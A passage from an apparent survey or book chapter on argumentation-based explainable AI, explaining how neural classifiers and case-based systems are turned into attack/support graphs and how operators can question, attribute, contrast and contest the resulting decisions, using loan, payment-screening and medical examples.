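The researchers first select the nodes that will appear in the explanation. These always include the inputs and the output to be explained, plus some neurons or groups of neurons from the layers in between. For a text classifier, they chose the neurons of the max-pooling layer, which keeps the strongest response of each pattern detector. For an image classifier, they chose the pattern detectors in the last convolutional layer. One node influences another if any path in the network leads from the first to the second, so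 the selected layers needn't be adjacent.

DAX then labels each influence as an attack or a support. In the simplest version, the label depends on the sign of the connection's weight multiplied by the activation of the neuron it starts from. Potyka's reading uses only the weight. Suppose the model measures income relative to the average, and this applicant's income is below average, so the input is negative. A positive weight then gives an attack in DAX but a support in Potyka's graph. Neither is wrong, but an operator who reads "income supports approval" should know whether it describes the model in general or this applicant.

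The strengths come from quantities that the network or an existing explanation method already provides. One option is layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backwards through the network, layer by layer. Sukpanichnant, Rago and colleagues explored this option for QBAFs in *LRP-based argumentative explanations for neural networks*. The team can check that the strengths behave sensibly, for instance that a strong attack lowers the strength of its target.

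Finally, the team decides how to present the graph, for example as a conversation, and how to depict each argument so that the user can understand it.

A DAX graph is a tree with the output at its root. A neuron that influences two others appears twice, so in the loan network the job would appear once under h1 and once under h2. This makes each line of reasoning easy to follow, but it multiplies the arguments. A full tree for the network with 30 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons would have more than 300,000 arguments. Selecting nodes makes DAX usable, but it can also leave out a disputed step. A merged graph contains some trace of every neuron, whereas a DAX graph won't show the fault if the team didn't select the layer where the model went wrong.

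Albini and colleagues report that three versions of DAX required little computation and passed a fidelity test that they devised. Participants in their experiments found the explanations comprehensible and in line with their own judgement. They also rated DAX as easier to understand, more insightful and more likely to inspire trust than LIME and SHAP. Inspiring trust has drawbacks as well as benefits here, because the operator has reason to doubt the explanation she was given.

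### Past cases as arguments

The arguments in all the graphs so far are neurons. Abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR) uses past cases as arguments instead, and an operator can usually tell what a past case means.

AA-CBR is itself a classifier, with two possible outcomes. Each past case has a set of factors and an outcome, and a default case has no factors and the default outcome. According to *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2021), a more specific past case attacks a less specific one, or the default case, if their outcomes differ. The new case attacks every past case that is irrelevant to it. *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2024) states explicitly that if several past cases could attack the same one, only the closest do.

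Suppose a bank grants loans by default and has two earlier cases on file:

- Case 1: The applicant had a career break, and the bank refused.
- Case 2: The applicant had a career break for parental leave, and the bank granted the loan.

Case 1 attacks the default because it is an exception to it, and case 2 attacks case 1 for the same reason. To get a decision, AA-CBR accepts every argument that has no attackers, rejects the arguments they attack, and then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The set of accepted arguments is called the grounded extension. If it contains the default argument, the new case gets the default outcome.

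A new applicant who took parental leave matches both cases. Nothing attacks case 2, so it is accepted, case 1 is rejected, and the bank grants the loan by default. If an applicant's break had nothing to do with parental leave, case 2 is irrelevant, so the new case attacks it. Case 1 is then accepted, and the bank refuses the loan.

An applicant can use such a graph to argue that the bank recorded her leave wrongly, that case 1 was itself a mistake, or that a further case is missing. But the same openness means that a single case can have a large effect. *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) gives an example in which adding one past case flips the prediction. Suppose the bank adds a case 3, a refusal for someone with a career break, parental leave and a part-time job. Case 3 attacks case 2, so for the next applicant with those three factors, case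 1 is reinstated and the loan is refused. If case 3 was a clerical error, the new refusal rests on that error. The default outcome also needs checking, because it applies whenever no relevant case attacks it.

The graph has one argument for each past case, plus the default and the new case, so a bank with ten thousand past cases has a graph of just over ten thousand arguments. The operator only needs the part that bears on her case. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) shows such a part for a decision about welfare eligibility, as a tree of cases marked as winning or losing. The factors include the person's age, contributions and capital. The technical report also derives relevance from the splits of a decision tree, so nobody has to define by hand when one case is more specific than another.

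Because the graph makes the decision, an explanation drawn from it describes how the decision was made. But that only helps an operator whose organisation uses AA-CBR to decide. If the bank already has a neural network, the team could feed the network's past decisions to AA-CBR as cases and obtain a graph of precedents. This graph would approximate the network, and the team would have to measure how often the two agree on new applicants. The network almost certainly doesn't decide by comparing people with past cases, and even perfect agreement wouldn't show that it does.

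Three papers from 2025 extend AA-CBR. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* adds supports between cases and lets a case that supports an attacker count as an attacker. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* uses language models to work with cases whose factors nobody has listed. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* applies AA-CBR to images after a neural component has divided each image into objects.

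A successor, *Deep Arguing* (2026), trains a neural network and an argumentation framework together. Its arguments are data points, as in AA-CBR, but the system learns how they relate instead of deriving the relations from listed factors. The network can be a multilayer perceptron for tabular data, or a convolutional or residual network for images. The paper reports accuracy competitive with ordinary deep networks on both kinds of data. If this result holds up, accuracy becomes a weaker reason for using an opaque model.

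These hybrids still leave part of the decision unexplained. The operator can see that one image counts as an exception to another, but a neural network determined what the images contain or how they compare. If she thinks the network missed an object, she can't find out why from the argument graph.

### Descriptive accuracy

Before anyone questions a graph, the team has to check that its attacks and supports are true of the model. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* (Albini, Rago and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a medical system that predicts a high risk of some disease and, in its explanation, mentions a high value in the patient's blood test. The patient changes his lifestyle to bring the value down. If the prediction would have been the same without that value, his effort was wasted. He may lose trust in a correct diagnosis, or never find out and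 go on trusting a misleading explanation.

They call the missing property descriptive accuracy and define three forms of it for probabilistic classifiers, which are models that give each possible outcome a probability. In outline:

- Naive descriptive accuracy is the simplest. It treats an explanation as a claim with the inputs that are the grounds for it, and requires that these inputs really bear on the outcome. The blood test fails here.
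- Structural descriptive accuracy applies only to classifiers whose structure is known, such as Bayesian networks or chains in which one classifier's output feeds the next. The relations in the explanation have to match that structure. If a chain first predicts continuous employment and then the loan decision, an edge that runs from "breaks" straight to "refuse" misdescribes it.
- Dialectical descriptive accuracy is the most demanding of the forms that apply to any probabilistic classifier. It concerns the signs: what the explanation presents as a support should raise the probability of its target, and what it presents as an attack should lower it.

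Albini and colleagues prove that neither LIME nor SHAP is guaranteed to satisfy any of the three definitions. They also modified both methods to follow the classifier's structure, which guarantees structural accuracy but not the other two. LIME, SHAP and the modified versions often violated the definitions in experiments with a range of Bayesian and chained classifiers. Their own method, DARX (dialectically accurate relational explanations), satisfies all three because it builds its bipolar framework only from relations that satisfy them.

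A user study tested whether the dialectical form matters to people, and found that the form mostly matched participants' judgement. This is evidence that it describes what people expect "supports" and "attacks" to mean. The study doesn't show that an accurate graph improves anyone's decisions, or that people notice when a graph is wrong.

*On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI* points out that one argument per feature is often not enough to give every edge an accurate sign, because a feature can help in one range of values and hurt in another, or its effect can depend on other features. If a model favours middle-aged applicants over both the young and the old, no single edge from "age" to the output has the right sign for every applicant. A method can omit the edge, which leaves the framework incomplete, or the team can split the argument into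 several, such as "under 30" and "over 60", which makes the graph larger.

### Tests for a disputed edge

Descriptive accuracy suggests a test of SpArX graphs that the usual faithfulness scores leave out, which is to remove an input from the original network and check whether the output changes as the graph implies. The locally merged loan graph had the right output but presented the career break as a support. One extra run of the original network without the break raised the output from 0.658 to 0.825, so the support is false.

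The same idea works inside the network. If the small graph has an edge from one cluster to another, the team can switch off the corresponding connections in the original network and see whether the output moves in the direction the edge implies. It can also rebuild the graph with more clusters and check whether the edge remains, with the same sign. Because edges survived so poorly in the experiments of Peacock and colleagues, I think a team should do this for any edge that an operator wants to dispute, even if the average scores look good, since an average over a whole dataset can hide a bad fit for her case.

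This takes little computation for a small network, but the original model must remain available for testing. It may not be if a vendor supplies only the outputs.

### Hidden neurons and very large models

A graph can pass every one of these tests and still mean nothing to the operator. In the loan network, the job supports h1 and the career break attacks it, so it is tempting to label h1 "continuous employment". Its activations for the four possible applicants show that the label is wrong:

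| Job | Career break | Continuous employment under the bank's rules | Activation of h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.500 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.881 |
| no | yes | no | 0.269 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.731 |

An applicant with a job and a break is not continuously employed under the bank's rules, but h1 outputs 0.731 for her, which is closer to its value for the one applicant who qualifies than to its values for the others. If the team had labelled h1 "continuous employment" anyway, she would have objected to a definition that the network doesn't apply. This network has only two inputs, and a neuron that responds to thirty may not match any concept that people have a word for. A cluster of such neurons is even less likely to match one.

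SpArX can describe a hidden argument with a word cloud of its most important inputs, while DAX lets the team choose how to depict it. A word cloud is a feature attribution for a single neuron, so it has the same limitations that the graph was supposed to overcome.

The largest models lack even an exact graph to start from. Potyka's reading depends on fixed weights between neurons and on sums of weighted activations. Large language models contain skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers, and normalisation layers. Kim and Lee leave skip connections to future work and say that normalisation layers may need additional processing. Large language models also rely on attention, which computes from each new text how much every word should influence every other, so the connections between words have no fixed weights to translate into attacks or supports. Size alone might also make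 the translation impractical, since the largest network that Kim and Lee tested has about 4.8 million weights and large language models have billions.

DAX could in principle select a few nodes from such a model, but the team would have little basis for knowing whether they were the right ones. Alternatively, the team could have the language model write arguments and build a QBAF from them. The QBAF would then determine the decision, though it wouldn't show how the model came up with the arguments.

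## Questioning the framework: why, why not, and what would change the result

Once the team has a graph that is small enough to read and has passed its tests, the operator can question the result. She may want to know why the system accepted or rejected a claim, which arguments counted most, what would have changed the outcome, or why the result differs from last week's. Most of these questions have their own method, and graphs where arguments are only accepted or rejected need different methods from QBAFs.

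Suppose a bank's system screens outgoing payments and refers some of them to a human reviewer. For one payment, an accept-or-reject framework contains six arguments:

- R: Refer this payment, because the amount is unusual.
- S: Amounts like this are normal at this time of year.
- H: The customer has a long, clean history.
- T: The earlier seasonal payments went to a different supplier.
- V: The seasonal pattern rests on a single year.
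- K: The account changed hands last month.

S and H attack R, T and V attack S, and K attacks H.

### Why an argument is accepted

The set {R, T, K} is admissible, so the system can accept R. An operator who sees only this set still has to work out which member answers which objection. A dispute tree does that for her by arranging the arguments as a debate between a proponent, who defends R, and an opponent:

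1. R goes at the root and belongs to the proponent.
2. Below each of the proponent's arguments go all the arguments that attack it. These belong to the opponent.
3. Below each of the opponent's arguments goes one argument that attacks it, which the proponent chooses.

The last two steps repeat as long as there are attacks to add. The tree defends R if every attack has a reply and no argument appears on both sides. The proponent's arguments then form an admissible set, and every admissible set that contains R yields a tree of this kind.

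In the payment example, S and H go below R, K goes below H, and either T or V goes below S. An operator worried about the customer's history can look under H and find K. If she knows the account never changed hands, she can dispute K.

If the graph may contain cycles, deciding whether such a tree exists is NP-hard. Without cycles it is easy, because one can compute the grounded extension, as AA-CBR does. The tree can still be far larger than the graph, because an argument appears once for every route that leads to it, so an interface would probably have to open one branch at a time.

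Since either T or V is enough, the operator may wonder which arguments the decision needed. Borg and Bex (2020) define sufficient and necessary arguments in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*. A set of arguments is sufficient for accepting R if its members don't attack each other and together they defend R against all its direct and indirect attackers. An argument is necessary if no admissible set contains R without it. Both definitions count only arguments connected to R by a chain of attacks.

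For the payment, {T, K} and {V, K} are both sufficient, and K is the only necessary argument. Disproving T would therefore not change the result as long as V stands, but disproving K would leave R undefended against H. Knowing this can help her decide whether to trace old supplier invoices.

Checking that a given set is sufficient is quick. Showing that an argument is necessary can take much longer, because one has to rule out every admissible set that contains R without it. There may also be no necessary argument at all. In the seven-argument example that Borg and Bex use, an argument A has two separate defences, C by itself or E together with G, so neither defence is necessary. (They also list E by itself as sufficient, but another argument attacks E and only G answers it, so by their own results E should not qualify alone.)

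### Why an argument is rejected

If the account had not changed hands, K would not be in the graph, nothing would attack H, and the system would reject R. Rejection is harder to explain than acceptance because one has to show that no defence works, instead of showing one that does.

Borg and Bex call an argument necessary for the rejection of R if removing it makes R acceptable. H meets this condition, but S doesn't. Their definition of a sufficient reason for rejection is looser. Any direct attacker of R qualifies, because accepting it would rule R out. S is therefore a sufficient reason, even though T and V both defeat it. An operator given S as the explanation would prepare a reply to an objection that had already failed.

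A strong explanation of the rejection avoids this. It is a part of the graph, including all attacks between its arguments, in which R is rejected and stays rejected whichever other arguments one adds back. {R, H} is a strong explanation because no argument in the graph attacks H, while {R, S} is not, because R becomes acceptable when one adds T back. {R, H} is also the smallest strong explanation, since R alone would be acceptable. The operator can therefore ignore the dispute about the season and concentrate on the customer's history.

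The guarantee covers only arguments already in the graph. If she finds evidence that the account did change hands, that is a new argument, and it can still overturn the rejection.

Refuting a proposed strong explanation requires finding arguments to add back and an admissible set that then contains R, which is as hard as deciding acceptance. Finding the smallest explanation also requires a search over candidates, and n arguments besides R give 2ⁿ of them. A faster compromise is to start from the full graph, try dropping each argument once, and leave it out if the rest still passes the test. This takes only n tests, and the result is usually good enough for an operator. No further argument can be removed from the resulting explanation, although a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the graph.

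### How much each argument contributed

In a QBAF version of the example, again with invented numbers, the claim "refer this payment for review" has a base score of 0.5. "Unusual amount" (0.6) supports it, and "long customer history" (0.4) attacks it. "Seasonal pattern" (0.5) attacks "unusual amount".

Under DF-QuAD, the seasonal pattern halves the strength of "unusual amount" to 0.3. The attack on the claim then exceeds the support by 0.1, so the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If the bank refers payments at 0.5 or above, this one goes through.

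The operator may now ask which argument mattered most. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, set out three ways to attribute a claim's strength to the other arguments:

- Removal: delete the argument and its edges, recompute the claim, and subtract the new strength from the old.
- Shapley values: add the arguments one at a time to the bare claim, and average each argument's effect over all orders.
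- Gradient: change the argument's base score very slightly, and divide the change in the claim by the change in the base score.

They give these results for the payment:

| Argument | Removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual amount | +0.15 | +0.225 | +0.25 |
| Long customer history | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Seasonal pattern | −0.15 | −0.075 | −0.30 |

"Unusual amount" has the largest Shapley value, ties for second place under removal, and comes last by gradient. The signs agree, but an operator who asked for the most important argument would get a different answer depending on the method.

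The removal and Shapley columns differ because of the edge between the season and the amount. By itself, "unusual amount" raises the claim's score by 0.30. The seasonal pattern reduces that increase by 0.15 and has no other effect. Removal counts this reduction twice, once for each argument. Deleting the amount lowers the score by only 0.15, because the season had already cancelled the other 0.15, and deleting the season raises the score by 0.15. The removal scores therefore add up to −0.20, although the claim moved by only −0.05 from its base score. Shapley values split the reduction evenly, 0.075 to each argument, and add up to −0.05. History affects the claim independently of the other two arguments, so both methods give it −0.20.

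The gradient instead measures the effect of a small change to a weight. History ranks first because it attacks the claim directly. The seasonal pattern affects the claim only through "unusual amount", and it dampens the effect of any change to that argument's weight.

An operator who turned to argumentation because she distrusted feature attributions again has several methods and several rankings, but her position has improved somewhat. "Absent" now has a definite meaning, because removing an argument deletes a node and its edges without anyone having to choose a reference population. She can also see the edge that causes the disagreement and do the arithmetic herself. Unlike SHAP scores, these numbers summarise a graph she can still inspect, so she can use them to decide where to look and then read the edges. But if the graph only approximates the model, the numbers are exact only for that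 approximation.

They also become slow to compute or unreliable in larger graphs. Removal requires recomputing the claim's strength once per argument. Exact Shapley values require its strength for every subset of arguments, which is infeasible for the 400-argument graph left after compressing a 20-layer network, so one would have to estimate them from a sample of argument orderings.

### An argument that both helps and hurts

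The methods can even disagree about the sign. In a different payment, "unusual amount" has a base score of 0.9 and nobody has mentioned history or season. The argument that the payee is new has a base score of 0.5. It supports the referral, since fraudsters often use new payees, but it also attacks "unusual amount", since there is no usual amount for someone the customer has never paid.

The claim's strength is about 0.86. Without "new payee" it would be 0.95, so that argument's removal score is −0.09. Its Shapley value is +0.08, because in half of the orders in which the arguments can be added, it comes before "unusual amount" and has nothing to attack yet. Its gradient score is +0.05. The operator would be wrong to conclude from the positive Shapley value that the claim would be weaker without "new payee".

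One remedy is to attribute the result to the edges instead of the arguments, as in the Shapley scores that Peacock and colleagues used to test merged networks. The edge from "new payee" to the claim gets +0.175, and the edge from "new payee" to "unusual amount" gets −0.075. She can then see both roles and dispute them separately. In the first payment graph, edge scores would add no information, because each argument has only one outgoing edge and the edge's score equals the argument's.

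This example also shows why it can be hard to predict the effect of a large change from that of a small one. As the base score of "new payee" rises from 0, the strength of the claim falls from 0.95 to a low of about 0.86, when the base score is 0.44, and then climbs to 1.

### What would change the result

For the first payment, the operator may care less about who contributed what than about how close the decision was. A counterfactual explanation answers by giving base scores that would bring the claim to a chosen strength. The claim returns to 0.5 when support and attack are equal, which she can achieve in any of three ways:

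- Lower the history's base score from 0.4 to 0.3.
- Lower the season's base score from 0.5 to one third, so that "unusual amount" has strength 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.
- Raise the amount's base score from 0.6 to 0.8.

The change to history is the smallest, but not necessarily the most reasonable. If she has no evidence about the customer's history and good evidence that the seasonal pattern is thin, she can argue only for the second option. Both options also change the weights of reasons. She can learn from them that the payment would reach the threshold if history counted for less, but not which facts about the customer would have had that effect.

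*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea from one claim to the order of several. The inputs are the desired order of the final strengths, such as "approve" above "reject", and the arguments whose base scores may change. A strength change explanation is a set of new base scores for some of those arguments that produces the desired order. Its size is the sum of the changes, and it is optimal if no explanation is smaller.

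The question about a single threshold is a special case in which the claim must equal an added dummy argument with base score 0.5 and no edges. If only the season may change, the answer is one third. If the amount and the history may change too, the best answer is to lower history by 0.1. If the claim must end up strictly above the threshold, there is no smallest change, because the claim can always exceed the threshold by a little less. The paper therefore also defines explanations that are within a stated margin of the best possible.

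Some questions have no answer, and Kampik and colleagues prove a few useful conditions for when this is so:

- If none of the changeable arguments has a path to either of two claims, their order can't change.
- If two claims have the same attackers and supporters and their own base scores are fixed, their order can't be reversed under DF-QuAD or the two other common semantics in the paper. The operator would have to question a base score or an edge instead.
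- An explanation certainly exists if the claims' own base scores may change and the claims have no attackers or supporters.

The cases in between require a search, which the paper does by gradient descent. The program measures how far the current strengths are from the desired order, nudges every changeable base score in the direction that reduces the error, and stops after at most 100 rounds. The researchers tested it on random layered graphs under DF-QuAD, with 100 graphs of each shape. An attack or support edge linked each argument to every argument in the neighbouring layers. The table gives the share of graphs for which the search put the last layer's arguments in the desired order.

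| Arguments per layer | Only first layer may change | Only middle layers may change | All may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 32, 16, 3 | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 8, 32, 16, 8 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 3 | 3% | 87% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 8 | 0% | 24% | 99% |

The search took between a few hundredths of a second and about seven seconds on average. Success is easier in the last column, because if every base score may change, one can put the final arguments' scores in the desired order and set all the others to zero. The one failure disappeared when the search had 1,000 rounds. The search also succeeded every time on graphs that the researchers had built to have a solution with one layer fixed. A failure elsewhere doesn't prove that no explanation exists, since gradient descent can get stuck.

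The first column matters most to an operator who can only question the inputs, and it is almost all zeros. DF-QuAD is probably the main reason. Eight attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.996, as do eight supporters. In a densely connected graph, the two sides therefore nearly cancel and each argument stays close to its base score, so changes in the first layer hardly affect the last. Graphs with few edges, like the payment example, don't have this problem. The paper uses only synthetic graphs because no public benchmark exists, and leaves real disputes to future work.

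### Why the result changed after an update

The system's graph may itself change overnight, when new transactions arrive or someone revises a weight. An operator who sees that yesterday's referral has turned into an approval will want to know which of the changes was responsible. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2024), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, compare the graph before and after an update, and look for changed arguments that explain why two claims have swapped places or drawn level. They define three kinds of explanation:

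- A sufficient explanation is a set of arguments whose changes alone would have altered the order.
- A counterfactual explanation is a sufficient one that also restores the old order if one undoes its changes and keeps all the others.
- A necessary explanation is a sufficient one that shares at least one argument with every other sufficient explanation, with nothing superfluous in it.

The dummy argument at 0.5 works here too. Suppose yesterday the payment's graph had no seasonal pattern, history's base score was 0.35, and the claim stood at 0.625. Overnight the seasonal pattern appeared, history's base score rose to 0.4, and the claim fell to 0.45. The seasonal pattern alone would have lowered the claim to 0.475, below the threshold. The change to history alone would have left it at 0.6, so removing the seasonal pattern restores the referral. The seasonal pattern is therefore a sufficient,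 counterfactual and necessary explanation, and the operator can ignore the change to history.

If history had instead risen from 0.35 to 0.7, either change alone would have been enough, so each would be a sufficient explanation. But undoing only one would no longer restore the referral. The smallest counterfactual explanation would contain both changes, as would the necessary explanation. An operator who learned only about the season might get it corrected and be puzzled that the payment still went through.

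Kampik and colleagues prove that explanations of all three kinds exist whenever the order has changed, and that otherwise the only explanation is the empty set. A search finds them by testing sets of changed arguments, starting with the smallest. It can skip arguments with no path to either claim and any set that contains an explanation already found. Even so, 20 relevant changes give more than a million sets in the worst case, so the method suits frequent small updates better than a complete revision.

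The method has two other limits. It counts all the changes to one argument as a single change, so if an update gives the seasonal pattern both a new weight and a new edge, the method can't show which of them mattered. Undoing only some of the changes may also create a cycle in which the claims have no defined strength, which the method could wrongly count as a change of order. The researchers avoid this by considering only combinations without cycles. They also write that real applications of QBAFs are still too new for them to evaluate the approach in practice.

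### Why this claim and not another

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. The operator might see that the system prefers to ask the customer for confirmation, and wonder why it didn't refer the payment for review. Listing the reasons for confirmation would not answer her question if those reasons also favour review.

Yin and colleagues therefore attribute the difference in strength between two claims to individual arguments, by computing each argument's attribution to both claims and subtracting one from the other. Suppose the second claim, "ask the customer to confirm", also has a base score of 0.5, and that "unusual amount" supports it but history doesn't attack it, since even a long-standing customer can answer a text message. Its strength is 0.65, compared with 0.45 for the referral. Measured by removal, the amount contributes +0.15 to both claims and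 the season −0.15 to both, so neither affects the difference. History contributes −0.20 to the referral and 0 to confirmation, which accounts for the whole gap of 0.20.

The paper shows that subtraction is the only rule for combining the two attributions that meets three modest requirements. Swapping the two claims should only reverse the sign. An argument that bears on just one of the claims should keep its ordinary attribution to that claim. And an argument's contribution to A over B, plus its contribution to B over C, should equal its contribution to A over C. The result assumes that the underlying attributions ignore unconnected arguments, as all three methods above do. The third requirement also saves work. With 30 possible treatments for a patient, there are 435 pairs, but 29 contrasts are enough to work out an argument's contribution to all of them.

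The three attribution methods still disagree, and each has a property that the other two lack. With the removal version, deleting an argument with a positive score always narrows the gap between the claims. The gradient version always correctly predicts the effect of a small change in a base score. The Shapley version accounts for the whole gap, after a correction for any influence the two claims have on each other.

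An invented medical example in the paper shows the benefit of contrastive explanation. The system prefers an antiviral (strength 0.36) to an antibiotic (0.24). The possibility of asthma counts against both drugs, so it matters when each is explained separately but has almost no effect when they are compared. A raised white blood cell count hardly affects the antiviral's strength, but it is a strong reason for the antibiotic, so it weighs heavily against choosing the antiviral instead.

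The researchers also tested whether contrasts can expose a bias they had planted. They took 5,278 records from the COMPAS data on reoffending risk and changed the labels of African-American defendants, raising about 70% of the low ratings to medium and about 70% of the medium ratings to high. They then trained a small neural network on the altered data and translated it into a QBAF. For one African-American defendant whom the network rated medium, race had the smallest attribution of the eight inputs (−0.0175) but the largest (0.2764) in the contrast between medium and low. Over 141 similar cases, using contrasts moved the average rank of race from 5.16 to 2.62.

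The planted bias probably explains the first result. It moved people from low into medium and from medium into high, so the two effects of race on the medium rating largely cancelled. The contrast with low isolates one of them. However, the method only subtracts one attribution from the other, so it can't reveal anything that the two separate attributions don't contain. The figures imply that race had an attribution of about −0.29 to the low rating, and anyone who had also looked at that rating would have noticed it.

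The choice of the 141 cases also favours the method. The researchers selected defendants whose rating dropped to low when only their race was changed, so race was certain to matter to this contrast. The paper doesn't report how often a contrast would single out race in a network without the bias. An operator who suspected discrimination could have made the same change to a defendant's race without a QBAF.

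Contrasts seem more useful when she doesn't suspect a particular factor but knows which alternative she expected. She has to choose that alternative carefully, because comparing medium with high could have made race appear to count in the defendant's favour. Yin and colleagues haven't yet tested whether contrastive explanations help people understand a QBAF better, but they plan to do so in user studies.

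## Objecting to the explanation in a dialogue with the system

The operator's questions so far leave the graph unchanged. If she learns that the system referred a payment because the account changed hands, but she knows the account still has the same owner, another question won't help her. She needs to state her reason for objecting and get a reply that takes it into account.

Work on explanation as a dialogue goes back to expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to problems such as diagnosis. They could print the rules behind their advice, but could do little more for a user who didn't understand the printout. Around 1990, Johanna Moore and William Swartout built an explainer that kept a record of how it had planned each answer, so it could try another approach if the user didn't understand. Alison Cawsey's *Generating Interactive Explanations* (1991) describes a system that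 planned its explanation during the conversation and let the user interrupt. In this work, the user was mainly a learner, and the dialogue was meant to repair her understanding.

*Argumentation Theoretical Frameworks for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Demollin, Shaheen and colleagues, 2020) uses the philosopher Douglas Walton's distinction between explanation and persuasion dialogue. In an explanation, both sides already accept the conclusion and one helps the other understand it, whereas in a persuasion dialogue they dispute the conclusion itself. If an operator disagrees with the system's conclusion, a system that can only explain will keep explaining it.

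Their example is an imaginary system that recommends parole on the basis of age and past violations. If a user asks why it granted parole, it can answer that there were no past violations. If he asks whether his ethnicity affected the decision, the system has no ready answer because ethnicity isn't an input. It would have to check whether ethnicity correlates with the data it does use, and this could expose a bias that nobody had looked for.

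Conversational explainers often respond to dissatisfaction by offering other information. TalkToModel runs whatever new query the user types. In *Behaviour Trees for Creating Conversational Explanation Experiences*, Wijekoon, Corsar and Wiratunga (2022) arrange several explanation methods in a tree, and the conversation moves through it depending on whether the user is satisfied with each method. A clinician who wonders why a system marked an X-ray as showing a fracture can ask to see similar images. But if she objects that the line on the X-ray is an old, healed fracture, showing her more images doesn't address her objection.

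### The Explanation-Question-Response protocol

Castagna, McBurney and Parsons (2024), in *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue*, define a set of rules for such conversations, called EQR for short. One side gives the explanation and the other challenges it. Apart from moves that only open and close turns, there are five things to say:

- State: put forward the explanation, or answer a question.
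- Ask: request the grounds for something the other side said.
- Deny: give an argument against something the other side said.
- Concede: accept the other side's last point, or admit to having no answer.
- Reject: refuse the other side's last point.

The system opens by stating its explanation, and the operator must ask about it or deny it. The two sides then take turns. In each turn, a side either answers the question it was just asked, or concedes or rejects the last point and then makes one new challenge.

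The dialogue has two further rules. First, when the system finishes a turn, it must have defended the explanation against every attack so far, and when the operator finishes hers, at least one argument against the explanation must be unanswered. Second, the operator can't repeat an attack that the system has already countered, since otherwise the dialogue might never end.

The dialogue stops when one side has no challenge or answer left. If that side concedes the last point, the other side wins. If it rejects the point, the result is a draw.

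Under the protocol, the system opens the dialogue about the referred payment by stating R, that the amount is unusual and someone should review the payment. The operator denies R with S, that such amounts are normal at this time of year. The system rejects S and denies it with T, that the earlier seasonal payments went to a different supplier. The operator concedes T but denies R again with H, the customer's long, clean history. The system rejects H and denies it with K, that the account changed hands last month. If the operator has no reply to K, she concedes and leaves, and the system wins.

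The system has defended R with the admissible set {R, T, K}, as a dispute tree would. Castagna and colleagues prove that the explainer wins or draws a finished dialogue exactly when the initial explanation belongs to an admissible set, so the protocol adds no new standard of acceptability. The operator benefits because she hears replies only to objections she has. If she can also add her own arguments, such as a document showing that the account never changed hands, the graph grows and the result can change.

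The burden of proof is on the system. EQR treats a question as an attack, so a single question the system can't answer defeats the explanation. This suits an operator who has doubts but no counterargument yet. It also means that an explanation can be defeated even if its conclusion is true. In the paper's example, someone says that it will rain soon because it is windy and dark clouds are coming. When asked for his grounds, he cites a television channel's forecast, and the other person replies that the channel is unreliable, especially about the weather. If he concedes this, he loses the dialogue, even though it may still rain.

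Castagna and colleagues also claim that a dialogue won by the explainer has four properties of a good explanation, including exhaustivity and the transfer of understanding. The proofs are only sketches, and they show less than the properties' names suggest. Exhaustivity means that the system answered every question the operator asked, but she may not have known what to ask. Understanding counts as transferred because both sides are assumed to have agreed on a common vocabulary beforehand. User studies would be needed to test whether people understand more after such a dialogue, and the paper leaves these to future work.

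### EQRbot

EQRbot doesn't run the protocol, although the two share a name. An early sketch of the protocol in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) mentions the chatbot as a separate system that would communicate better if it adopted the protocol. The full version two years later still lists that adoption as future work.

*EQRbot* (Castagna, Garton and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that sends messages over Telegram to patients who use CONSULT, a system that helps people with chronic conditions follow their treatment plans. CONSULT builds an argumentation framework from sensor readings, health records and clinical guidelines, and computes which treatment arguments are acceptable. It then fills in a template with the patient's current state, the expert source, the field of expertise, the advice, its expected effect, and the goal and value it serves. In the paper's example,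 the completed template cites the British NICE guidelines on managing COVID-19, which recommend paracetamol, and adds that this should reduce the patient's fever and headache. According to the survey *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), the advantage of such templates is that they show the reasons behind a claim.

The template comes with ten standard questions about its parts, such as whether the expert is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and whether following the advice would have a bad effect. If the patient isn't satisfied, the bot asks for her question and its context. It removes very common words, reduces the others to their dictionary forms, and returns the stored explanation that shares the most words with what she typed. This repeats until she is satisfied or realises that she needs a health professional. Kakas, Michael and Dietz (2024) note in *Computational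 argumentation* that the bot uses no machine learning and that its knowledge base is constantly updated with the patient's data.

A patient can question the advice in this way but can't really object to it, because her messages never reach the part of CONSULT that evaluates arguments. If she writes that the guideline is out of date, the bot looks for the stored explanation with the most similar wording, which will probably be the one explaining why the guideline is reliable. This limitation is defensible in medicine, since CONSULT tells its users to take conflicts to their doctor. The paper compares EQRbot with an earlier baseline and with other argumentation-based chatbots and reports improvements, but these don't make EQRbot a good example of how to let users contest an explanation.

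### Private graphs and a shared one

In an argumentative exchange, the person's arguments do enter the calculation. Rago and colleagues give each agent, human or machine, a private QBAF with its own base scores and its own gradual semantics. An agent's stance on the explanandum is positive if it gives the explanandum a strength above 0.5, negative if the strength is below 0.5, and neutral at exactly 0.5. The agents also share a graph that contains attacks and supports but no base scores. At the start, this graph holds only the explanandum. The exchange then proceeds as follows:

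1. The agent whose turn it is copies an attack or support from its private graph into the shared one, or passes.
2. The other agent adds it to its own private graph. If the argument is new to this agent, it chooses a base score for it.
3. Both agents recompute the strength of the explanandum and announce their stances, but not their numbers.

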